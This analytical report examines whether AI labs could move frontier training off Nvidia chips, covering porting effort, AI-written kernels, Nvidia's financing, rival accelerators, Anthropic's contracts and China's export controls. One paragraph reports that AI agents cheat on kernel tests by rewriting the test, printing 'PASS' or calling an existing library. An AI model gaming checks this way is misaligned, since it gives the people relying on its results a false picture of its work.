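Engineers found those faults because mathematics problems have known answers, but a training run has no known correct result to check against. Its main signal is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, and a small error may leave the loss looking normal for weeks. The developer can train the same model on Nvidia chips for comparison, but this requires a second run, and rounding alone makes the results of the two runs diverge, so somebody has to judge whether a difference is harmless.

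Moving inference to new chips is less risky than moving training. A company can send 1% of its users' requests to the new chips, compare the answers with those from the old ones, and switch back if the new answers are worse. A faulty calculation during inference spoils one answer, but during training it changes the model's parameters, and every later step builds on that change.

Inference also requires porting less code, because it needs only the forward calculation. Training needs a second version of most kernels to compute the corrections. For attention, the backward kernel must reconstruct the scores, then compute separate corrections for queries, keys and values. Training also needs software that updates the parameters, saves the state of the run and restarts it after a breakdown, all across one tightly connected cluster.

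Ported code that runs slowly is also less of a problem for inference, provided the chips are cheap enough. In training, a drop in utilisation from 40% to 20% doubles the number of chips needed. The previous section's example run would need 292,000 H100s instead of 146,000, use more electricity and have more breakdowns.

The difference between training and inference is shrinking because inference on large models has become a distributed job. Frontier laboratories now process prompts on some machines and generate answers on others, and they spread a model's experts over many GPUs. According to Shan and colleagues, open software for Nvidia's chips has combined these two techniques since early 2024. The first public recipes for doing this on AMD chips came in January 2026. AMD has since become much faster, and it was competitive on MiniMax M3, a recent open-weight model, almost as soon as the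 model was released.

### How long a switch takes

The shortest published estimate is in a November 2026 report by JPMorgan's Michael Cembalest. According to NDTV Profit's summary, one AI developer said it could get its models onto AMD GPUs in three days, down from six to 12 months a year earlier, because newer AI models did the engineering. NDTV Profit does not name the developer, but the figures match those Anthropic gave to prospective shareholders four days before the report came out, so the two accounts are probably one piece of evidence.

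In the version Tom's Hardware examined, Anthropic said its Claude Mythos Preview model had ported or written "almost 100% of the kernels" with "basically no human intervention". A footnote on the slide limits the claim to prompt processing, the stage in which a model reads its input, for one Anthropic model on the MI355X, "at a useful level of performance". Anthropic has not said whether the three days also covered the stage in which the model writes its answer, or how fast the model ran compared with Nvidia's chips. The six to 12 months is an estimate from earlier projects, so nobody measured how long the same job takes with and without Claude.

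Anthropic's claim does not cover training. The company also already used several kinds of chip, so its code presumably contained few assumptions that hold only for Nvidia. A laboratory that had used only Nvidia chips might need longer. Anthropic is a more credible source on AMD's chips than AMD is, because it buys chips rather than selling them, but it does sell Claude, and the claim promotes Claude's programming ability.

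OpenAI engineer Philippe Tillet gave a similar account at an AMD event in July, saying that one person had confirmed within a few days that everything worked on AMD's new Helios racks. He did not claim that OpenAI had trained a frontier model on them.

Public evidence on porting pretraining is much weaker. HotHardware's *AMD Zyphra GPU Cluster Gives Birth To ZAYA 1 MoE AI Model* describes a language model that the company Zyphra trained entirely on AMD's MI300X GPUs. The model has 8.3 billion parameters and uses 760 million of them for each token. AMD put the cluster's maximum achievable speed at 750 quadrillion FLOP per second. The example run in the previous section would have to sustain about 77 times that speed. Zyphra's result shows that AMD's software can pretrain a real model, but HotHardware does not report how long the preparation took.

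Even if the software work takes only three days, a laboratory still has to wait for enough chips. OpenAI announced its agreement with AMD in October 2025 (Exame, *Chips de IA*, 2026) and expected to bring the first Helios systems online in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026). Anthropic signed with AMD in July 2026 and expects its first Helios racks in the first half of 2027. For both companies, the wait for the first chips is about as long as the software work used to take, or longer.

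Frontier compute is growing 4.2-fold a year, so a laboratory that added no compute for three days would fall about 1% behind, and one that added none for six to 12 months would fall behind by a factor of two to 4.2. A laboratory can avoid most of this loss by continuing to buy from Nvidia while it prepares the switch, as OpenAI and Anthropic are doing, but not if its Nvidia supply is suddenly cut off.

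Engineers can do some of the porting before the new chips arrive, but Anthropic's three-day port was to AMD's MI355X, and its contract is for the MI455X, which has a different instruction set. Test hardware is also scarce. Shan and colleagues write that AMD's internal software teams have less than a tenth of the stable GPU capacity that Nvidia's have, and that AI agents worsen the shortage because each agent needs GPUs to test its code. They still think AMD has a great chance of closing the gap if it solves this shortage and its difficulties manufacturing Helios, though they put the chance at zero in their first article on AMD's software.

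A failed attempt to switch chips can delay the move longer than a slow one would. Shan and colleagues say Microsoft dropped AMD in 2023 after the MI300X, because of unreliable memory and poor software, and skipped AMD's next two chips. Microsoft now plans to return to AMD with the MI455X.

### Kernels written by AI models

Research results on AI-written kernels are less encouraging than Anthropic's account, though they have improved quickly. In August 2025, AMD researchers published GEAK, an agent that writes GPU kernels. On 30 tasks that experts had solved, it got 19 right, and its kernels ran on average at 92% of the speed of the experts' kernels. By July 2026, AMD was saying that some AI-written kernels beat the most heavily hand-tuned ones.

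Correct kernels are often no faster than what PyTorch already provides. In *KernelBenchX*, a benchmark published in May 2026, 46.6% of the correct kernels were slower than PyTorch without its compiler, and the median speedup was 1.0008, or almost none. Speedups also varied widely between GPUs. The typical kernel's speedup was 2.15 times as large on its best GPU as on its worst, and the largest ratio was 21.4. The GPUs that the benchmark names are all Nvidia's, so a kernel's speedup can fail to carry over even between Nvidia GPUs.

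*How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) found that the same AI model, given the same prompts, wrote correct kernels on 10.7% of first attempts in the programming language Triton and on none in CUDA. Most of the CUDA failures were errors in the surrounding code that prepares and launches the kernel. Agents can read the error message and try again, so the result probably understates what they can do. Of the kernels OpenAI's GPT-5.6 wrote, 22 passed full verification, with a median speedup of 1.235 times and a maximum of 3.057 times.

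A faster kernel speeds up only its own part of a training step. If attention takes 20% of the step and a new kernel is 1.235 times as fast, the whole step gets 3.8% shorter. *KForge* (2026) addresses this by testing AI-written kernels inside complete models, across four kinds of accelerator and six ways of programming them. However, it compares them with software for running finished models, not with a large training run.

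AI models also cheat on these tests. Shan and colleagues found safeguards in AMD's published tools against agents that rewrite the test, make the program print "PASS", or call an existing library instead of writing a kernel. GEAK at one point mistakenly scored the original kernel instead of the agent's version. *CuTeGen* (2026) inspected every kernel by hand and excluded speedups that came from using less precise numbers. One kernel rewrite that passed AMD's own checks made a complete model about 22% faster on the MI355X.

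A more ambitious remedy is to prove that a kernel is correct. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) translates the PyTorch original and a limited subset of CUDA into Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check, and uses a second tool to rule out clashes between threads. Its proofs account for rounding, and they exposed faulty kernels that had passed both ordinary tests and proofs that treat numbers as exact. Such proofs could remove much of the guesswork from porting a kernel, but they would not detect an overloaded network or a faulty chip.

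AI-written kernels mostly shorten the first stages of moving training to another chip. Someone still has to check the result at full scale, and the same tools help Nvidia. Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, said in April that the company used "a ton of AI" for its own kernels and that nobody knew its architecture better. If Nvidia's and a rival's kernels improve equally, Nvidia keeps its lead in speed, but customers still need less work to switch.

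### Nvidia's investments and guarantees

Nvidia also ties customers to its chips by investing in them. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia Has Become a Banker to the AI Boom* puts Nvidia's stakes in other companies at $72.5 billion in August 2026. Those companies include many of the cloud companies and AI laboratories that buy its chips. According to The News International's *Is Nvidia's OpenAI financing deal circular risk?*, a September 2025 letter of intent mentioned an investment of up to $100 billion in OpenAI. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang later said this was "never a commitment", and Nvidia bought $30 billion of shares. OpenAI's finance chief said the company uses the money it raises mainly to acquire GPUs from Nvidia.

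The newer deals rely on guarantees. *Bond traders agonise over $70 bn of shadow credit backstops* (Seligson and Barbuscia) explains how these usually work. A company set up for the purpose borrows money, buys chips and leases them to a customer. If the customer stops paying, the company leases the chips to someone else or sells them, and the guarantor covers the remaining shortfall up to the guaranteed amount. Suppose Nvidia guarantees 25% of a $10 billion project, or $2.5 billion, and the customer fails when $7 billion of debt remains. If the chips bring in $4 billion, Nvidia pays $2.5 billion of the $3 billion shortfall and the lenders lose the rest.

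Nvidia said on 17 November that it could have to pay up to $118 billion under its guarantees, including $105 billion for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio, according to the German market report *500 Milliarden-Dollar-Versprechen ohne Geldfluss*. Nvidia had not yet paid anything under them. Each Ohio guarantee takes effect only once its building is ready, according to *Who Pays First* (Perera, 2026). Nvidia expects the first building to be ready in its fiscal year 2029, which starts in January 2028.

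On one reading, these deals lock customers in. The cheaper loans are available only for Nvidia's chips, so a rival has to beat the financing as well as the hardware. If a guarantee lowers the interest rate on a $10 billion loan by three percentage points, the borrower saves $1.2 billion over four years, assuming it repays the principal at the end. A rival without such backing would have to charge about 12% less for its chips to match that saving. Once the data centre is full of Nvidia's machines, its owner also has a strong reason to keep the software that runs on them.

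The other interpretation is that Nvidia is paying for capacity that nobody else would fund. Mint's *Nvidia is the central bank of AI* reports Huang's argument that Nvidia's support helped sound projects that could not borrow enough at the right price. The best evidence for his argument comes from lenders. Marc Rowan, head of the investment firm Apollo, said many smaller cloud companies would struggle to get financing without Nvidia's guarantees. Six financial firms gave Nvidia letters of intent for up to $500 billion of such lending in August, but by November no money had flowed, and investors wanted guarantees above the 25% that Huang had offered.

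A small cloud provider that exists only because Nvidia guaranteed its loans adds computing capacity that would otherwise be missing, but it is also in no position to choose AMD chips. In two Australian deals, Nvidia agreed to rent any computing power the provider could not sell, in return for a share of revenue above a set level. Fortune (2026) quotes Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, defending Nvidia's investments partly because of "the ecosystem they build on Nvidia's platform". She evidently saw keeping customers on Nvidia's software as one benefit.

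For the frontier laboratories, the lock-in looks weak. OpenAI took Nvidia's money and still signed with AMD. Anthropic did the same before selling shares to both chipmakers at its stock-market launch. Exame writes that in the revised version of JPMorgan's report, Nvidia's chips account for only 28% of the capacity, in gigawatts, in deals that large AI laboratories have announced for 2026 or later. Nvidia's competitors offer money too. Broadcom guaranteed $30 billion of a $35 billion deal for Anthropic's TPUs, a far larger share than Nvidia's 25%. Shan and colleagues calculate that AMD's share-based rebates to OpenAI and Meta could exceed the full price of the chips if both companies buy enough and AMD's stock reaches $600.

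Financing can still affect training indirectly, because labs rent much of their compute. If Nvidia's guarantees lead the smaller cloud companies to install its chips, a lab that suddenly needs more capacity will find mostly Nvidia chips for rent.

How Nvidia allocates its chips could bind customers more directly than investment does. When chips are scarce, a company that designs its own might fear losing its place in Nvidia's queue, as some observers suspected in 2023. Outsiders know little about how Nvidia divides its supply, but one recent deal counts against the suspicion. In its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Nvidia announced that Amazon, whose Trainium chips compete directly with Nvidia's, would install another 2 million Nvidia GPUs by mid-2028, an average of about 250,000 a quarter.

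## Rival chips as training platforms

Outside China, Google's TPU is the only alternative to Nvidia's GPUs that a developer has publicly documented using to train whole frontier models. Anthropic says it also trains Claude on Amazon's Trainium, but doesn't say which versions. AMD has signed very large contracts, but Zyphra's pretraining run on AMD chips was far below frontier size. OpenAI designed its own chip, Jalapeño, to run finished models.

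The table compares these chips with Rubin, Nvidia's newest. Google publishes the ratings for Ironwood, and Amazon publishes those for Trainium3. The AMD figures come from the hardware site Wccftech, which reported them before AMD shipped the chip. The Jalapeño figures come from Shan, Xie and Nanos's *OpenAI Jalapeño* (2026). The TPU 8t figures are Google's totals for a 9,600-chip system divided by 9,600.

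| Chip | Peak speed (trillion FLOP per second) | HBM per chip | Chips in a scale-up domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin | 17,500 in 8-bit, 35,000 in 4-bit | 288 GB, 19.2 TB per second | 72 |
| Google Ironwood | 4,614 in 8-bit | 192 GB, 7.4 TB per second | 9,216 |
| Google TPU 8t | About 12,600 in 4-bit | About 208 GB | 9,600 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 2,520 in 8-bit | 144 GB, 4.9 TB per second | Up to 144 |
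| AMD MI455X | Up to 40,000 in 4-bit | 432 GB, 19.6 TB per second | 72 |
| OpenAI Jalapeño | 13,400 in 4-bit | 15.4 TB per second | 128, or 2,048 over slower links |

A developer could still do a frontier run on slower chips by using more of them. The earlier example run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days would need about 31,000 Ironwoods or 57,000 Trainium3s, compared with 29,000 of Nvidia's GB200s, assuming 8-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation.

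### Google's TPU

A TPU does most of its arithmetic in a systolic array, a large grid of simple units. Each unit multiplies two numbers, adds the result to a running sum and passes its data to the next unit, so the numbers cross the whole grid without going back to memory after every step. An Nvidia GPU divides the same work among many smaller matrix units, and its hardware schedules groups of threads as the program runs. The TPU saves the chip area that this scheduling takes up, but its compiler has to plan in advance when each block of data moves.

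Large grids waste capacity on matrices that do not fit them. If a grid is 256 units wide and a layer of the model is 520 numbers wide, the chip needs three passes. Those passes have room for 768 numbers, so about a third of the capacity goes unused. A developer can avoid the waste by making the layer 512 or 768 wide. Shan and colleagues describe this waste as a weakness of both TPUs and Trainium. The problem matters little to Google, whose chip designers work with the people who design Gemini, but a lab that shaped its model around Nvidia's chips may have to change the model or accept slower training.

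The scale-up domains in the table look far larger than Nvidia's, but they work differently. In an Nvidia rack, switches connect every GPU directly to every other. Google's training pods use a 3D torus, in which each TPU has direct links to six neighbours and data for a distant chip passes through the chips in between. For its new inference chip, Google replaced the torus with a layout that cuts the longest route from 16 steps to seven, according to ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). The torus suits training better, because many exchanges in training are between neighbours. Mixture-of-experts models send more data between distant chips, though Ironwood's close result against the GB300 on DeepSeek-V3 suggests that Google's system handles this traffic well.

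Google also uses optical switches to join groups of TPUs. The switches can form a group of almost any size or shape out of a pod. If a chip fails, the system routes around it, brings in a spare and restarts from the last saved state. Vahdat, in *Our eighth generation TPUs*, says Google engineered the TPU 8t for more than 97% productive time. At 97%, a 100-day run would lose three days. This is a design target, and Google has not published a measured figure.

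The TPU 8t, announced in April 2026, is the training chip in Google's first TPU generation with separate designs for training and inference. The inference chip, the 8i, has eight stacks of HBM to the 8t's six, because inference needs more memory for each unit of arithmetic. Google Cloud's product page, *Tensor Processing Units*, also recommends the 8i for reinforcement learning, where much of the work is generating answers. Google could therefore pretrain a future Gemini on the 8t and do its reinforcement learning on the 8i.

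Vahdat writes that an 8t pod has nearly three times the computing performance of an Ironwood pod. He gives 121 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second for the 8t pod, which is in 4-bit arithmetic according to ServeTheHome. An Ironwood pod reaches 42.5 × 10¹⁸ in 8-bit arithmetic. The ratio of these figures is 2.8, so Google's comparison appears to mix number formats, and a model that needs 8-bit precision would gain less. In 4-bit arithmetic, an 8t chip is a little over a third as fast as a Rubin GPU, and it would take 48 Rubin racks to match one 8t pod.

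For runs larger than a pod, Google built a new network called Virgo, which connects up to 134,000 TPUs. Its total bandwidth is 47 million gigabits per second, or about 350 gigabits per second per chip. Each GPU in Microsoft's GB300 racks has 800 gigabits per second for traffic outside the rack, but Google needs less because so much of its traffic stays inside the pod. Vahdat also claims "near-linear scaling" to a million chips in one cluster. In the latest MLPerf results, going from 2,048 Ironwoods to 8,192 raised the total chip time for the same job by 35%, although such a short test exaggerates the loss of efficiency.

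Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3 Pro is strong evidence that TPUs can train frontier models, but it does not specify which TPU generation was used and predates the 8t by five months. The case for the 8t still rests on Google's specifications. Google promised general availability by the end of 2026, and in late August its product page still listed the 8t as "coming soon". In November Hindustan Times described Ironwood as the latest widely available TPU. Customers can rent it through Google's cloud, and a few have begun installing TPUs in their own buildings.

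### Amazon's Trainium

Trainium also uses large systolic arrays. Amazon aims for low cost more than for the fastest possible chip, and increases performance by linking more chips. Fortune (2025) reported that Trainium3, launched in December 2025, has more than four times the computing speed of its predecessor and nearly four times the memory bandwidth. Those gains are for whole servers, and the largest server grew from 64 chips to 144, so each chip is only about twice as fast.

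By the makers' ratings, a full Trainium3 server matches a rack of 72 GB300s almost exactly in speed and memory. Each reaches about 360 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 8-bit arithmetic and holds 20.7 terabytes of HBM. Nvidia's Rubin rack is 3.5 times as fast with the same amount of memory. On paper, Amazon was therefore level with Nvidia's best rack for most of a year. No published test of a large training run shows whether Trainium3 keeps up in practice.

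In April 2026 Anthropic said it was using more than one million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips "to train and serve Claude". If that is accurate, Trainium is a clear counterexample to ServeTheHome's claim that Google is the only big cloud company that designs its own training hardware and that the others train on standard chips. Anthropic also called Amazon's cloud its primary training provider, but this is weaker evidence because Amazon rents out Nvidia GPUs too.

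Anthropic's statement does not specify how much of the work was training, but other figures allow a rough estimate. Epoch AI estimates that a single campus of Trainium2 chips provided about 42% of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025. In the first half of 2026, at least 66% of Anthropic's compute spending went to training, research and internal use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, leaving at most 34% for customers and free users. Even if that campus had run all the inference for users, Trainium2 chips equal to about 8% of Anthropic's compute would have been left for training, research or internal use. The 8% could easily be off, because the calculation combines figures from two periods and treats shares of spending as shares of compute. It also does not distinguish a final pretraining run from experiments.

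Developers can get Trainium only by renting it from Amazon, and most of it has gone to Anthropic. Amazon said in February 2026 that it had deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips, and in April Anthropic reported using over a million.

### AMD's Instinct GPUs

AMD's chips are the closest to Nvidia's in design. They are general-purpose GPUs that run many threads at once, and AMD sells them on the open market. The MI455X, part of the MI450 series, has 50% more memory than Rubin and slightly more bandwidth. AMD puts 72 of them in a rack called Helios, so its scale-up domain is the same size as Nvidia's. At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, a Helios rack could hold the data structures needed to train a model with 1.9 trillion parameters, compared with 1.3 trillion for a Rubin rack.

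In October 2025 AMD agreed to supply OpenAI with 6 gigawatts of GPUs. It signed agreements with Meta for the same amount in February 2026 and with Anthropic for up to 2 gigawatts in July. A site with Nvidia's Rubin GPUs needs about 2,500 watts per GPU. If AMD's Helios needs about the same, a gigawatt would power about 400,000 GPUs, roughly 11 times the 36,000 Rubins that the example run would take in 16-bit arithmetic. OpenAI's first gigawatt alone would then be enough for a frontier run once it is in place.

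But Helios has only just reached production. A Korean news report, 박's *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑…리사 수 "내년 매출 80% 이상 성장* (2026), said in November that AMD was increasing output that quarter, and cited Reuters as saying that Meta was still testing early systems.

Nobody has documented a frontier model pretrained on AMD chips. AMD announced in July that its partners had described using its hardware for "frontier training and inference", but the agreements it listed were mostly for Helios systems that customers did not yet have. *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs* (James, 2026) reports that Anthropic was already running the older MI355X. In Verdict's *Anthropic selects AMD Helios for 2GW GPU AI infrastructure*, Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown, says the company is optimising the new capacity "for training and serving Claude". This stated plan to train on AMD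 chips is stronger evidence than a seller's press release because Anthropic has already trained on other unfamiliar chips. But Brown names no specific Claude model, and the first racks will not arrive until 2027.

AMD's main advantage for other developers is that they can buy its chips without going through a rival laboratory or a particular cloud. Its customers for Helios include the large laboratories, Microsoft, Oracle and several small cloud companies. Manufacturers such as HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro will build the systems.

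### Chips designed by laboratories

OpenAI does not intend its Jalapeño chip for training. It introduced the chip in June as designed "from the ground up" for inference (OpenAI, 2026). Axios concluded in *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) that OpenAI still depends heavily on Nvidia, among others, to train new models. TechInsights, a chip-analysis firm, also expects OpenAI to rely on Nvidia for training (*OpenAI Jalapeño*).

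Jalapeño puts each group of cores next to its own slice of memory, which shortens the delay before data arrives. Nvidia's GPUs have a more complicated memory system and hide the delay by keeping many threads ready to run. Hiding the delay this way works well when a chip has a lot of work to do at once, but less well when a few users are waiting for quick answers. Jalapeño also has a cache that fetches data automatically, whereas TPUs and most other AI accelerators leave that to software. OpenAI uses its own AI models to write the chip's kernels.

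Some of Jalapeño's hardware would be useful for training. A rack connects 128 chips at 600 gigabytes per second each, and a slower network at 200 gigabytes per second extends the group to 2,048 chips. Shan and colleagues list the chip's power as 700 watts, compared with 900 to 1,150 watts for each half of a Rubin, and explain that OpenAI did not need more arithmetic speed for inference. Jalapeño could probably generate answers for reinforcement learning, since that is ordinary inference, but OpenAI has not announced such a use.

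Jalapeño could nevertheless reduce OpenAI's purchases from Nvidia. OpenAI used about half its compute for inference in 2025. If Jalapeño took over all of that, OpenAI would need about half as many Nvidia chips, but it would still depend on them just as much for training. It could also move the Nvidia chips it already has from inference to training, which would give it some protection if new deliveries stopped.

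OpenAI advertises that its chip took nine months to go from first design to finished plans for the factory, while Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from hiring the first engineers in mid-2024. Either is very fast for a chip, but production will increase gradually over 2027, with most of the output at the end of the year, more than three years after the first hires. Microsoft and Meta have worked on their own chips for longer with less success, according to the same article. Anthropic confirmed in August 2026 that it was looking into designing chips too.

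OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, told Axios that the company needed so many Jalapeño chips itself that it could not imagine selling them to other developers.

### What the comparisons with Nvidia measure

Most published comparisons between these chips and Nvidia's test inference.

| Chips compared | Workload | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ironwood and GB300 | Training DeepSeek-V3 on 8,192 chips | Ironwood took 11% longer | MLPerf |
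| TPU and GB300 | Running Qwen 3.5, an open-weight model | TPU ahead at most tested speeds | JPMorgan, through NDTV Profit |
| AMD and Nvidia GPUs | Inference | AMD ahead | JPMorgan, through NDTV Profit |
| AMD Helios and an unnamed competing system | Inference, text per dollar | Helios up to 30% ahead | AMD |
| Jalapeño and Rubin | Running open-weight models | Jalapeño ahead per megawatt, about level per dollar | OpenAI; Shan and colleagues |

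JPMorgan's AMD comparison is hard to interpret because NDTV Profit does not name the chips or the model. It reports that the bank considered memory and communication between chips as well as processing speed, so the comparison may be a ranking by specifications.

The Jalapeño tests are better documented. Shan and colleagues watched some of them in OpenAI's laboratory, though OpenAI supplied all the numbers. Jalapeño generated more text per megawatt than Rubin had in July, even though only Rubin used speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text for the large one to check. But the test used prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000, which are much easier to handle than the long, repeated exchanges of an AI agent. The models were also not the newest, and OpenAI had only engineering samples of its chip, while Nvidia was already starting to ship Rubin systems to customers.

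Good inference performance is weak evidence of good training performance, because the two put different demands on a chip. Suppose a Jalapeño runs a 70-billion-parameter model for one user, with the parameters stored as 4-bit numbers. The chip has to read all 35 gigabytes of parameters for every token, which takes 2.3 milliseconds. The arithmetic, two operations per parameter, takes about 0.01 milliseconds at peak speed. Memory is the bottleneck, since reading the parameters takes more than 200 times as long as the arithmetic. Serving many users together narrows the gap, because the chip can use each reading of the parameters for all of them. In training, each reading is used for thousands of tokens, so arithmetic speed and the network between chips usually matter more.

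Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, says Trainium offers "high performance at significantly lower cost", but he doesn't specify a workload or a competitor. Shan and colleagues attribute part of Jalapeño's low cost to Broadcom's profit margin, which is high but lower than Nvidia's. A laboratory that saves money this way can buy more chips for training, though Nvidia could offset some of that benefit by cutting its prices.

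### Anthropic's mix of chips

Anthropic has no chip line of its own but has avoided tying itself to Nvidia. In April, Anthropic (2026) said it trained and ran Claude on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, matching each workload to the chips that suited it best. By October, when it published its IPO prospectus, it had added AMD.

In October 2025 Anthropic arranged access to up to a million TPUs, with well over a gigawatt due in 2026 to train future Claude models, according to TechInformed. In April 2026 it signed an agreement with Google and Broadcom for several more gigawatts starting in 2027. An investor note by 22V Research (2026), based on a Broadcom conference call, puts the total at 5 gigawatts for 2027 and 10 for 2028. These figures are second-hand and far higher than what Anthropic has announced.

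Also in April, Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts of computing capacity. Amazon was to provide nearly 1 gigawatt of Trainium2 and Trainium3 by the end of 2026. The agreement extends to Trainium4, which Amazon has not yet released.

Tom's Hardware collected the terms from the prospectus:

| Partner | Chips | Amount | Period | Can Anthropic leave? |
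|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | TPUs | About $161 billion | Five-year leases, from 2026 | Only on default |
| Google | TPUs | At least $114.5 billion | 2026–2033 | Only if Google breaks the contract |
| Google and other TPU providers | TPUs | $125–150 billion | Delivery 2028–2031 | Not stated |
| Amazon | Trainium and others | At least $110 billion | 2026–2036 | Only if Amazon breaks the contract |
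| SpaceXAI | Nvidia | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Yes, at 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Microsoft | Nvidia | At least $44.9 billion | 2026–2033 | Only for breach or undelivered capacity |
| Nscale | Nvidia | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | In limited cases |
| Lambda | Nvidia | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | In part |
| AMD | AMD | Over $20 billion expected | From 2027 | Only if AMD breaks the contract |

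These amounts add up to between $782 billion and $807 billion. TPUs account for just over half and Nvidia chips for just under a third. Other press reports give lower totals. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* describes an earlier, confidential version of the prospectus, and UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* gives a range of $542 billion to $567 billion. Some of the deals grew between the two versions, and the largest total includes sums that Anthropic may never have to pay.

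The totals understate Nvidia's importance over the next two years. The SpaceXAI agreement costs $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, at full delivery, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. That is more than the Broadcom leases, which average $32 billion a year. If the other agreements are also spread evenly over their terms, Nvidia chips account for nearly half of Anthropic's yearly spending until the SpaceXAI agreement ends.

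Losing between a third and half of its compute would put Anthropic three to six months behind at the current growth rate of frontier compute. The delay could be longer if its other chips could not take over the work immediately, or shorter if its installed Nvidia chips kept running. A laboratory that could train only on Nvidia chips would keep falling further behind, because its compute would stop growing.

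Anthropic would lose about as much if it lost its TPUs. Its TPU contracts are also more restrictive than its largest Nvidia contract, since it must pay Broadcom and Google almost regardless of what happens. Anthropic can leave the SpaceXAI agreement easily, but from early 2027 SpaceXAI, which develops the competing Grok models, can also end it at 90 days' notice. Because Anthropic has spread its purchases, it depends to a smaller degree on several companies, some of which are its competitors, instead of heavily on one chip designer. In the version of the prospectus that CNA describes, Anthropic warns investors that the interests of Amazon, Google and Microsoft "may not be fully aligned" with its own.

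The engineering behind this is mostly secret. According to UA.News, Anthropic built software that distributes its work across all four kinds of chip. This is easiest for inference and for experiments that fit on one cluster. Anthropic has not said whether any single pretraining run has used more than one make of chip. Its engineers also have to maintain fast code for each platform, which they do with Claude's help. Under the July agreement, Anthropic and AMD will also use Claude to improve AMD's own software.

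Anthropic is also changing how it obtains chips. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, it leases the hardware itself, while other companies provide the land and electricity and run the data centre. This makes Anthropic less dependent on cloud companies, which could otherwise decide what equipment to install. The plan does not help with chip supply, since Anthropic still relies on others to deliver the TPUs.

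### Who can get the chips

Google's chips reduce other developers' dependence on Nvidia only if those developers can get them in large numbers. Anthropic can, but it is an unusual customer. It has early access to both TPUs and Trainium, investments from Google and Amazon, and enough revenue to promise the two companies hundreds of billions of dollars.

| Chip | How to get it | Who has large volumes | Evidence of frontier training |
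|---|---|---|---|
| TPU | Rent from Google; a few direct deliveries | Google, Anthropic | Gemini models; Claude, with no version named |
| Trainium | Rent from Amazon | Amazon, Anthropic | Claude, with no version named |
| AMD Instinct | Buy, or rent from many clouds | OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have ordered Helios | None documented |
| Jalapeño | Not for sale | OpenAI, from 2027 | None; OpenAI designed it for inference |

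Google makes the rival chip with the strongest training record, but it competes with its potential customers. The most widely available rival chip has no record of frontier training. A developer that distrusts Google could rent Trainium from Amazon, which also develops its own models but is less of a rival at the frontier. The developer would then have to compete with Anthropic for capacity.

A small developer can easily rent a few hundred TPUs or AMD GPUs, and may not need Nvidia at all to train a modest-sized model. At frontier scale, the waiting time matters more. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it. If a laboratory without such contracts lost its Nvidia supply and had to wait that long for other chips, frontier compute would grow four- to ninefold in the meantime. Hindustan Times quotes Joe Saluzzi, a partner at Themis Trading, as saying he has heard from people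 in the data-centre business that switching to another chipmaker is possible if it has enough chips to deliver.

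## China as a test of restricted supply

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to Nvidia's best chips, so China is the nearest thing to an experiment in frontier training without them. The experiment is imperfect because Chinese companies kept getting some Nvidia chips throughout, and because they also lost access to AMD's best chips and much of TSMC's manufacturing under the same rules. An American laboratory that lost only Nvidia would still have both.

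### The controls since 2022

The first rule, of 7 October 2022, covered advanced computing chips, the computers that contain them and chipmaking equipment, according to *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) by the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department. The bureau restricted chips that exceeded limits on both arithmetic speed and the speed of their links to other chips, including the A100 and H100. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers, with the same arithmetic speed as the originals but slower links. In October 2023 the bureau dropped the link-speed criterion, which ended sales of both chips. Nvidia replaced them with the H20, which has fast links but slow arithmetic.

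| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP per second) | Links to nearby chips (gigabytes per second, both directions) | Legal sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 600 | Until autumn 2022 |
| A800 | 312 | 400 | Late 2022 to October 2023 |
| H100 | 989 | 900 | None |
| H800 | 989 | 400 | 2023, until October |
| H20 | 148 | 900 | 2024 to April 2025; briefly allowed again later that year |
| H200 | 989 | 900 | 2026, under licence |

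A developer would need 6.7 H20s to match the arithmetic speed of one H100. The H20 is much better for inference because its memory is faster than the H100's. In April 2025 the American government stopped H20 sales too. It allowed them again that summer, but by then Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chip.

In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the far more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions imposed in January. Shipments to China could not exceed half of what Nvidia sold to American customers for domestic use, a third party had to test the chips in the United States, and the government collected a 25% tariff on them.

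On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the bureau's head, told Congress there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). His office does not seem to have been the main obstacle, since The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said he pressed his staff to approve sales faster. Deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent began in August, but most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them (Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*).

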